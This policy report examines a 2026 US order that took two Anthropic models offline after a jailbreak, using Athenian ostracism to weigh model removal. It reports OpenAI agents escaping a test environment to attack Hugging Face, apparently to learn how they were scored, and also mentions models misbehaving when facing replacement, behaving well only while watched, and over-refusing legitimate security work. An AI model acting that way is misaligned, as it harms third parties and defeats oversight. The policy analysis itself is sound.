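The law now backs some of these promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers that follow its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures that can include withdrawing it. The developer makes that judgement, but the AI Office can now demand the evidence for it. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty, but it can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company approaching one of its own thresholds can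 therefore change the rule, much like a president who is approaching a term limit and has the votes to amend the constitution.

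## What happened when a US order took two AI models offline in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It shut both off that Friday night because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Officials acted because of what people might do with the models, before anyone had shown that either model had caused harm.

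According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only the most skilled human experts are better than Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair flaws in their software. In Fable 5, the public version, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin of safety.

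### Two earlier quarrels

The government and Anthropic had been in dispute for months. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which no American company had been labelled before. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the military.

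Just Security dates the label to February. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, dates Trump's instruction to February and the Pentagon's declaration to early March, which may explain the difference. The label was a measure against a developer and covered even Anthropic's weakest models. It followed a dispute about contract terms, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

The second quarrel was about who could use Mythos. The government approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Officials threatened export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and Anthropic cut the company off. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency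 (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak may therefore have been only part of the reason for the order.

### From release to settlement

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. |
| 11 June | Amazon told the government that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shut them off for all customers. |
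| 26 June | The department allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public. |

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies.

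The next day, officials called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company left them running, and the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order mentioned only foreign nationals, but when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that it meant taking the models offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told him this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

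Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that government testers at the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the company's first fixes inadequate. Lutnick then restored access in stages. In his letter of 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

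In return for the full lifting of the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said his department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

### What the jailbreak proved

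The Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because attackers could get the same help from other models.

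Anthropic had other good arguments. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. Before the launch, testers from the company, outside organisations and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. A government that recalled models over every narrow bypass would soon have to recall all the leading ones.

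The officials' best reply is that they were worried about the abilities behind the safeguards. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so Fable was safe only as long as its safeguards held. Outsiders got past one safeguard within days, and even if they obtained nothing dangerous, someone else might. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level, which would explain why the government left weaker models alone.

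Some officials went further and claimed that the bypass had opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested a test to settle this. Testers would choose a flaw in real software that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not, then see whether the bypass let somebody exploit it with Fable. Neither side has published such a test. Anthropic's comparison shows what the researchers obtained, but a determined attacker might have obtained more.

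On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case on this point, because other people can test the models it named. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. But she seems to have been the only outside expert to have read it. Anthropic also says CAISI researchers found both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That would weaken the case for the order, though CAISI had reportedly rejected the first repairs.

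The reason for including Mythos 5 is less clear. Its users were vetted partners who already had permission to use its hacking abilities, so a bypass of Fable's safeguards gave them little new. Officials may have been thinking of the quarrel over the telecommunications company. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick's letter described a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models.

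### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he had refused. Another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

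People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the first call included no details of the threat. Officials also accused the company of failing to honour the 2 June executive order on voluntary testing, but the government had not yet set up the testing scheme.

The two accounts may be easier to reconcile than Krikorian suggests in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, where he holds that they cannot both be true. Anthropic seems to have declined to withdraw the model that afternoon, while denying that it ever declined to repair it. Mowshowitz thought the government's evidence was nonsense, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down while it argued. A short pause would have done much less damage than the shutdown that followed. But 90 minutes is very little time to investigate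 a threat that nobody has described, and a company that gives in to every such call has no protection against a mistaken one.

### What the government did not publish

Reporters obtained copies of the unpublished order, which cited the 2018 export law and required a licence "until further notice". The government did not publish its technical assessment. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked to see the evidence. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested those models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

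At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). He named CAISI as the body that assesses models. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order, because the law did not require it. In August, five U.S. senators were still asking for criteria, notice, and a way for companies to reply or appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026).

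Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, accepts that Mythos may be dangerous, but argues that the power to switch it off, rather than the model itself, needed rules and had none. The government had published no threshold, written finding or independent review, and had given Anthropic no way to contest the scope of the order. The government could have published the standard it was applying without revealing the details of the bypass.

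The settlement did not fill these gaps. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick's final letter did not specify what would bring the controls back, and offered no hearing or appeal if they returned.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its customers got no warning and had no say in the negotiations. Spencer Fane points out that ordinary contracts are poorly suited to an 18-day suspension, since they may give credits for short outages and let customers leave after very long ones. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

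Security teams objected most strongly. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than 80 security leaders signed it over the first weekend, and nearly 150 had signed by 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Stamos said that Fable could show that a flaw was exploitable, which helps people fix it, but that only the Mythos models could turn that demonstration into a complete automatic attack.

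Krikorian's figures suggest how useful the tools were. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that an earlier version of Mythos had found in Firefox. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, but developers had repaired only 97. About 94 per cent of the reported flaws were still unrepaired, so a pause of less than three weeks in finding new ones may have done less harm than the letter implied. Losing the models would have mattered more to teams that used them to write the repairs.

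The order also worried America's allies. Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to reports that Mowshowitz quotes. The controls also shut out the British institute that had helped test Fable. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Stamos said companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. The five senators noted that shares in one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension. But Chinese labs were releasing strong new models around then, so the order may explain only part of the rise.

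Those releases also limited what the order could achieve. Krikorian cites British tests in which the earlier version of Mythos completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten tries and GPT-5.5 completed it in two. Ten tries are too few to rank the models, but the results do not suggest a wide gap. An export control could at best help temporarily, until other models caught up. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but argues that governments should put more effort into repairing vulnerable software.

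### What the order gained

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak allowed only routine defensive work, so the classifier's main effect may have been to inconvenience legitimate users.

Anthropic's promises about future models may matter more. It agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help the testers, supply computing power for their research, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so the order expanded an existing arrangement. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler called the restrictions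 a step towards objective standards for all frontier models.

After the settlement, Anthropic published a draft scale of jailbreak severity that it had worked on with partners in Project Glasswing. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (no real concern) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
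|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same thing. | It greatly speeds up the work of experts. |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability. | It works on many kinds of target. |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts. | It works on the first or second attempt. |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work. | It is already public. |

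The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

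If weaker models really could match everything in the Amazon report, the June jailbreak would also start at CJS-0. The scale might have helped in June by focusing the argument on whether Fable gave an attacker anything new. But Anthropic helped write it, and the criterion that can end the scoring is the one the company had used to defend its own model. The scale is also better at grading what a jailbreak has already produced than what it might produce next, and officials were mainly worried about what might come next. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but that commitment does not include withdrawing the model.

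### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). OpenAI had delayed the public launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The wider release was still on hold on 3 July.

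The request about GPT-5.6 looks more like a restriction based on capability than a response to harm from general use, since the public had not yet used the model. The government lifted its order against Fable after Anthropic repaired a safeguard, which suggests that the order was based on evidence of risk. But an official also told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Under that rule, a developer could repair every known flaw and still need approval.

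OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best models for two weeks. Kessler later told Congress that companies knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, 2026). Nobody had told them to, according to the letter from the U.S. Senate. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

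In June, officials had feared that somebody might use Fable to attack a computer network, and in July OpenAI's models attacked one. The senators' letter of 3 August discusses both the June restrictions and the break-in, but mentions no order against an OpenAI model in response. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI withdrew any of the models involved. California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The main American response on record was therefore a lawsuit against the developer, which can defend itself in court.

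There are sensible reasons for the difference. The attack took place during an internal test, so shutting off a public service might not have prevented it. An export control restricts who may use a model, so it is little help when the model attacks on its own from the developer's computers. OpenAI also failed to contain the agents, which makes the company a natural target. Even so, the government acted within a day on a disputed warning in June, while a proven attack led to a lawsuit four months later. This suggests the strength of the evidence had little to do with the speed or severity of the response.

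The break-in also showed that strict safeguards can leave people vulnerable. According to the senators, the company under attack had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests.

### How the order compares with ostracism

| Feature | Ostracism | The order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | None | None, though officials mentioned a security threat |
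| Defence | No speeches, but two months for informal argument | No hearing, only phone calls on the day |
| Who decided | Thousands of citizens, by vote | The Commerce Secretary, at the president's direction |
| Procedure | The same known steps each year | No published procedure for withdrawing a model |
| Length | Ten years | "Until further notice", in practice 18 days |
| What the target kept | Citizenship and property | The weights and the right to offer other models |
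| Return | Automatic at the end of the term | When the department was satisfied, with a right to reimpose the controls |

The order had milder effects than ostracism. Eighteen days is far shorter than ten years, and Anthropic could keep offering its other models during the talks. But an Athenian politician knew the worst that ostracism could do to him and when it could happen, while Anthropic's customers could not tell whether they would lose the models for a week or for good.

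The Athenian procedure also limited the people who used it, who could remove only one man a year and had to persuade thousands of others to vote the same way. Lutnick needed no vote and could have sent similar letters to several developers on the same day. In this respect the order was closer to the Guelf captains' warnings in Florence.

An ostracised man also did not have to concede anything to return. Anthropic had to negotiate to bring its models back, and the terms included promises about models it had not yet built. An open-ended removal gives officials a reason to hold out for concessions that have little to do with the original danger, and it gives a company that is losing customers every day a reason to agree to them.

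## How far is an AI model like an over-powerful citizen?

During the dispute over Fable, a US official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. A rule like that restricts a model because of its ability, regardless of what it has done. Aristotle gives the classic argument for treating a person this way in the third book of *Politics*, where he explains why democracies ostracise.

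### "A God among men"

Aristotle argues that each reason people give for claiming power would justify more than its supporters intend. If wealth entitles the rich to rule, the richest man should rule the other rich. The same goes for good birth and for virtue. If the many should rule because they are stronger, a smaller group that was stronger still could replace them. He concludes that none of these claims gives anyone a strict right to command the others, so citizens should share in governing and being governed.

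Aristotle argues that this arrangement breaks down if one man's virtue and political ability are beyond comparison with everyone else's. Such a man is like "a God among men". Treating him as an equal would be unjust to him, and making laws for him would be absurd, because laws suit people who are roughly equal. Aristotle mentions a fable in which the hares demand equality in an assembly of animals. He leaves out the lions' reply, which is usually given as "Where are your claws and teeth?"

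Aristotle says that democracies prize equality above everything, so they ostracise people who stand out. Other governments do the same in their own way. When the tyrant Thrasybulus asked his fellow tyrant Periander for advice, Periander silently cut down the tallest ears of corn until the field was level. Athens humbled its strongest allies, and a chorus-master turns away a singer who is louder or better than the rest. Aristotle concludes that where everyone acknowledges a person's superiority, the case for ostracism has "a kind of political justice".

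Aristotle had serious reservations about ostracism. He thought it was only second best, and that a good lawgiver would design the state so that it never needed it. Cities had used it in factional quarrels, not for the good of their constitutions. He also doubted that an ideal city could use it against a man of outstanding virtue. Nobody would say that such a man should be expelled, but nobody could reasonably rule over him either, so everyone should gladly obey him as king for life.

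### Is superior capability enough?

Aristotle holds that ostracism may suit a man with too much strength, wealth or popularity, but that a man of supreme virtue should be made king. An AI model's skill at finding software flaws is closer to strength, since people can use it well or badly. By his reasoning, the skill gives the model no claim to rule, and it would be a reason to remove the model only if nobody could hold the model to any rules.

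That condition is hard to meet when a developer runs the model on its own computers. Few people could match Mythos 5 at its speciality, but it had little power to resist when Anthropic switched it off in an evening.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They think people could lose control of AI in two steps. Growing capability would first give AI systems more power, and people would then become unable to restrain that power. They expect capability to keep growing, so they want to block the first step by limiting what each system can reach. Engineers can already give a program access only to the files it needs, or install a circuit breaker that halts it when it crosses a safety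 threshold. Aristotle's lawgiver follows the same strategy when he arranges the state so that ostracism is unnecessary.

Limits of this kind work only if the model cannot get past them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without being given that trust. A model that can take power nobody gave it is dangerous because of its capability, and a government might reasonably withdraw it until its developer had built stronger limits. But the reason for withdrawal would then be evidence of risk, and it would no longer apply once the limits were strong enough. Capability alone would be reason enough only if no limits could contain any model at that level, and one badly contained test does not establish that.

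### Copies, successors and rivals

Unlike an Athenian, a model can run as thousands of copies at once. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long institutions run by future AI could last, points out that such systems need not age or die. Copies stored in many places would also protect them against accidents and assassination. The study assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and owners who want it to last. Today, having many copies makes a model harder to remove only when some are outside its developer's control, as with open weights, which nobody can recall.

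Copies of a model also share its flaws. An Athenian's treason did not prove that his friends were traitors, but a jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on the others, which is a good reason to withdraw a flawed model everywhere at once. Narayanan and Kapoor compare heavy reliance on one model with the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a single worm could infect huge numbers of computers, so they want more models in use. Having more would also make removal less disruptive, because customers could switch to another model.

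Ten years of exile took a large part of a politician's career. A model's stored weights do not age, so it could return after ten years unchanged, though far out of date. Its developer would probably have released several stronger models in the meantime. The Athenians did not have to worry that exiling Themistocles would soon bring them a more formidable replacement. To keep a level of ability out of use, a government would have to restrict every model that reached it, including models nobody had built yet. More models would reach that level as the technology improved, until the rule covered ordinary products.

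Competitors limit the effect of removal even sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts US companies seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones.

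Suppose a government withdrew a model for ten years and a foreign competitor matched it after seven months. The withdrawal would keep the ability scarce for those seven months, but for the remaining 113 the model's customers would go without it and the public would be no safer. Seven months could still be valuable if people used the time to repair vulnerable software, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run. The estimates of this delay are for general ability, so competitors could take more or less time to match a particular dangerous skill. Even so, the estimates are a reason to prefer a short suspension with a definite task to anything as long as an ostracism.

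Removing a leader can also encourage rivals to compete. *Pruning of the People* cites Nietzsche's view that ostracism was originally a "stimulant" and not a safety valve. He thought the Greeks removed a man who was too far ahead so that the rest would start competing again. Withdrawing a dominant AI model could likewise give other companies a chance to win its customers. That would be welcome if the worry was one company's dominance, but it would also give more companies a reason to build models with the same ability, which would be a problem if the worry was the ability itself.

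### Whose power is it?

An over-powerful Athenian had his own money, friends and reputation, whereas a model has no property and holds no office. Its developer collects the revenue, and the company or government agency that uses it makes decisions with its help. Retiring the model leaves the developer with the wealth, staff and computers it needs to train another.

A government that removes a model may also be one of its most powerful users. When the Commerce Department began to lift its June order, it restored access to selected companies and government agencies before the public. There were security reasons for this. But a state becomes more powerful if it can take a model from everyone else and keep using it, whereas the Athenian people as a body did not become more powerful by exiling a politician.

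*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more alarming version of this problem. Many rulers have fallen because their soldiers joined a coup or did nothing to stop it. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with obedient AI systems would no longer have to fear this. The AI would then resemble a tyrant's bodyguard more than the tyrant, like the poor citizens who protected Tyndarides in Syracuse. Withdrawing the systems might stop the ruler, but only if it happened before he was secure. Exiling him would be closer to ostracism, but it would leave the systems for his successor.

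*Pruning of the People* quotes a modern account that ostracism suited Athens because political ties there were mostly personal, so removing a leader could dissolve his group or at least disable it for a while. Plutarch described this as undoing the *hetaireia*, the circle of friends who supported a politician. The three votes against the tyrants' friends suggest that ostracism did not always work at once.

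Retiring a model breaks up much less organised support. GPT-4o had devoted users, but they shared a liking for a product, and most of them had no reason to organise until OpenAI took it away. A note in *Pruning of the People* describes a similar effect in politics, where politicians who have been shut out attract new followers through the publicity. The political scientist Kaltwasser calls this the "boomerang effect".

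Most models stay in place more because of dependence than loyalty. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system, train their staff to work with it and build other software that depends on it. Retiring a model disrupts these arrangements, but most customers rebuild them around another model from the same company.

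Removal would work best against a group of AI agents. If hundreds of agents running on one model began to act together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, switching off the model would stop them all at once. Ostracism could not break up a faction so completely. Switching off the model would fail, however, if the agents had copied themselves to computers the developer did not control.

### Would the threat of removal deter anyone?

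According to Plutarch, fear of ostracism kept the young Pericles out of politics and made Nicias avoid attention. Developers can feel a similar fear. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues repeat an old remark, usually credited to the English judge Lord Thurlow, that corporations have neither bodies to punish nor souls to condemn, but developers stand to lose a great deal of revenue if a model is removed.

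Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of threat has worked on American companies that make self-driving cars. Regulators were fairly permissive, but they could always revoke a licence. Cruise, which expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after neglecting safety. Four companies are too few to prove the point, and one of them, Tesla, carried on despite lawsuits and a reputation for testing its cars on its customers. Regulators revoked Cruise's licence after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian along a street, so the other companies could see what had gone wrong and try to avoid it.

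If governments threatened to remove models for their capability alone, a developer's only sure protection would be to build weaker models or make strong ones look weak. It might stop publishing alarming test results, or keep its best model for its own use. In June, officials could cite Anthropic's warnings about how dangerous such models were, which gives other companies a reason to say less. A government that wants developers to be careful and honest has to threaten removal for carelessness and concealment instead.

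It is much less clear that the threat of removal could deter a model. The model would have to expect removal, prefer to avoid it and behave better for that reason. Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, so they may act as if they prefer to avoid it. But good behaviour that depends on fear is of little use if the model can tell when nobody is watching. Athenians could tolerate a politician who held back only because he feared exile, since the Assembly reconsidered ostracism every year. Someone testing a model cannot easily distinguish this kind of restraint from deception. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful because developers can examine a model's internal workings, an option Athenian voters did not have with Alcibiades.

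Removal can also improve models without frightening them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The next robot would behave better because its designers had learned from the first one's failure, whether or not it could feel fear. But this process corrects only the faults that people notice, so it may leave in place a model that misbehaves when no one is watching.

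Some legal scholars fear that people and AI systems with conflicting goals could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other first. Instead of threats, they propose letting such systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict. Ostracism offered aristocrats a similar bargain by letting the loser keep his land. Critics reply that AI systems might soon have no reason to trade if they could copy themselves and do every job more cheaply than people. An Athenian aristocrat, by contrast, always needed other people, at least to work his land and vote for him.

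### Who is wronged?

Constant objected that exile wronged a citizen whom no court had convicted, however much the city gained. His objection applies to AI only if removing a model wrongs somebody, and people disagree about who that would be.

People who regard AI as property would say that withdrawing a model does not wrong the model itself. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has long argued that robots are things people own and that treating them as persons is a mistake. Even if she is right, a removal could still be unfair to the model's owner and to the people who rely on it.

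Narayanan and Kapoor focus on these people. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected harm, burdens people who are not responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal rule-making process. They argue that an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. The June 2026 order had all three. Officials feared what attackers might do, Anthropic and its customers bore the burden, and the Commerce Secretary acted through an unpublished letter.

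The best precedent for opponents of withdrawing AI models without proof of wrongdoing is encryption. The US government once used export controls to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The officials were right that criminals would use it, but they underestimated its value to everyone else. The comparison is weaker for AI agents, since encryption software cannot break into a company's computers on its own.

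Narayanan and Kapoor were answering Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson doubts that AI is a normal technology. By their account, he thinks AI's dangers are unusual because they can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies keeping some products off the market. If he is right, a withdrawal may leave customers much worse off without wronging them, much as a city delays drivers but does not wrong them when it closes a bridge that might collapse. Customers could still fairly ask to see the evidence for the withdrawal, as drivers could ask to see the engineer's report.

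The remaining possibility is that removal wrongs the model. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that an AI with the same psychological and social characteristics as a human would deserve the same moral consideration. Nobody knows whether any current model comes close. Starlight considers it disrespectful to retire models that object. Anthropic accepts that models may have interests and preserves their weights partly for that reason.

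Even if models have interests, it is hard to say how removal would affect them. A suspended model whose weights survive might be more like a sleeping person than an exiled one. It is also unclear whether the interests would belong to the model as a whole or to each running copy. If they belong to each copy, the end of every conversation might matter more than a retirement. Deleting the weights would be the most serious step, because nobody could make amends later. The uncertainty is therefore a good reason to store a model's weights, which costs little, but not to keep a dangerous model running.

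### A centre of power or a tool

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues come closest to treating AI as an over-powerful citizen. They argue that some AI systems have become a fourth centre of power alongside people, states and businesses. A system qualifies if others have to plan around it, they treat its outputs as decisions, and they cannot easily bypass it. The claim is about what the systems do, so it does not require them to be conscious, just as courts treat companies as actors without supposing that they have minds.

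Most of the measures Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose would take authority away from AI systems without removing the systems altogether. An AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it. AI could be barred entirely from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims, and local communities could refuse to have a system used on them. These measures resemble term limits and disqualification from office more than exile, because a system that lost one role could keep others. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also list bans, export controls and kill switches among the ways a state can check AI, so their view allows for harsher removals.

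Some of the theory's examples fit it badly. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to set grades for students whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down many students from disadvantaged schools, and after protests the government dropped it within days. It was not hard to bypass, since ministers could discard it so quickly. A British program for detecting welfare fraud is a better example. It wrongly flagged about 200,000 claims, and front-line staff relied on results they could not explain. The government paused parts of it after public criticism but kept the underlying approach.

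Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool, though a very important one, and would govern it mainly through the people who use it. Their example is a criminal who asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so making it refuse such requests would hurt honest users and barely slow the criminal. Email filters and secure browsers would do more good. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that the limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, where it cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

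This view supports narrow removals, in which a regulator could revoke a careless operator's licence, halt one product or cut off an abusive user while the model stayed available to everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building models and bans on open weights because such rules would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. They expect that concentration to do more harm than the misuse the rules would prevent.

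Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on defenders keeping up, and the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Anthropic had reported suggests that in open-source software they were not. The approach also offers less when agents act on their own, because there is no malicious user to cut off, although a regulator could still act against the developer that failed to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where a state's own use of a model might be most dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects more broadly that superintelligent AI could bring far greater changes than the word "normal" suggests.

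Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger depends on who is using a model and what it can access. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think it depends on how much people have come to rely on a system's decisions. Neither view makes the most capable model the obvious one to remove. By the second test, a crude program that decided who received welfare payments could have far more power than a brilliant model that nobody relied on.

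## What would a sound rule for removal without proof look like?

Capability alone is a poor guide to which model to remove, so a rule has to consider what a removal would achieve. Let p be the chance that a particular harm occurs while the model is in service, H the size of that harm, r the share of the expected harm that removal would prevent, and C the cost of removal. On average, removal does more good than harm if

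p × r × H > C

Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a model in service carries a 1 per cent chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, and that withdrawing it for 90 days would cost its users and developer $50 million. The expected damage is $100 million. If withdrawal would prevent 90 per cent of it, the benefit is $90 million, more than the cost. But if rivals offer the same ability, attackers can switch to another model, and withdrawal may prevent only 10 per cent. The benefit is then only $10 million, so the model should stay in service.

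r is probably the easiest quantity on the left to estimate, because testers can give other models the same task. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5. The company tries to stop users from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but treats searches for flaws those models can find as low risk.

Ginsburg, Huq and Landau, in *Democracy's Other Boundary Problem*, propose much the same test for barring politicians from office: the danger a politician poses to democracy must outweigh the damage the ban does to it. They criticise South Korea's Constitutional Court for banning a small party with pro-North Korean views in 2014 without asking whether the party could realistically achieve its aims, which in this report's terms means the court considered H but neglected p.

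If H is as large as human extinction, even a tiny probability of harm seems to justify any removal. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so C could be just as large. They add that restrictions in democracies may not lower the overall risk, because research would continue in authoritarian states. These are good objections to stopping AI development altogether, but they are weaker against suspending one model for a few weeks, since other models would still be available to help in a crisis.

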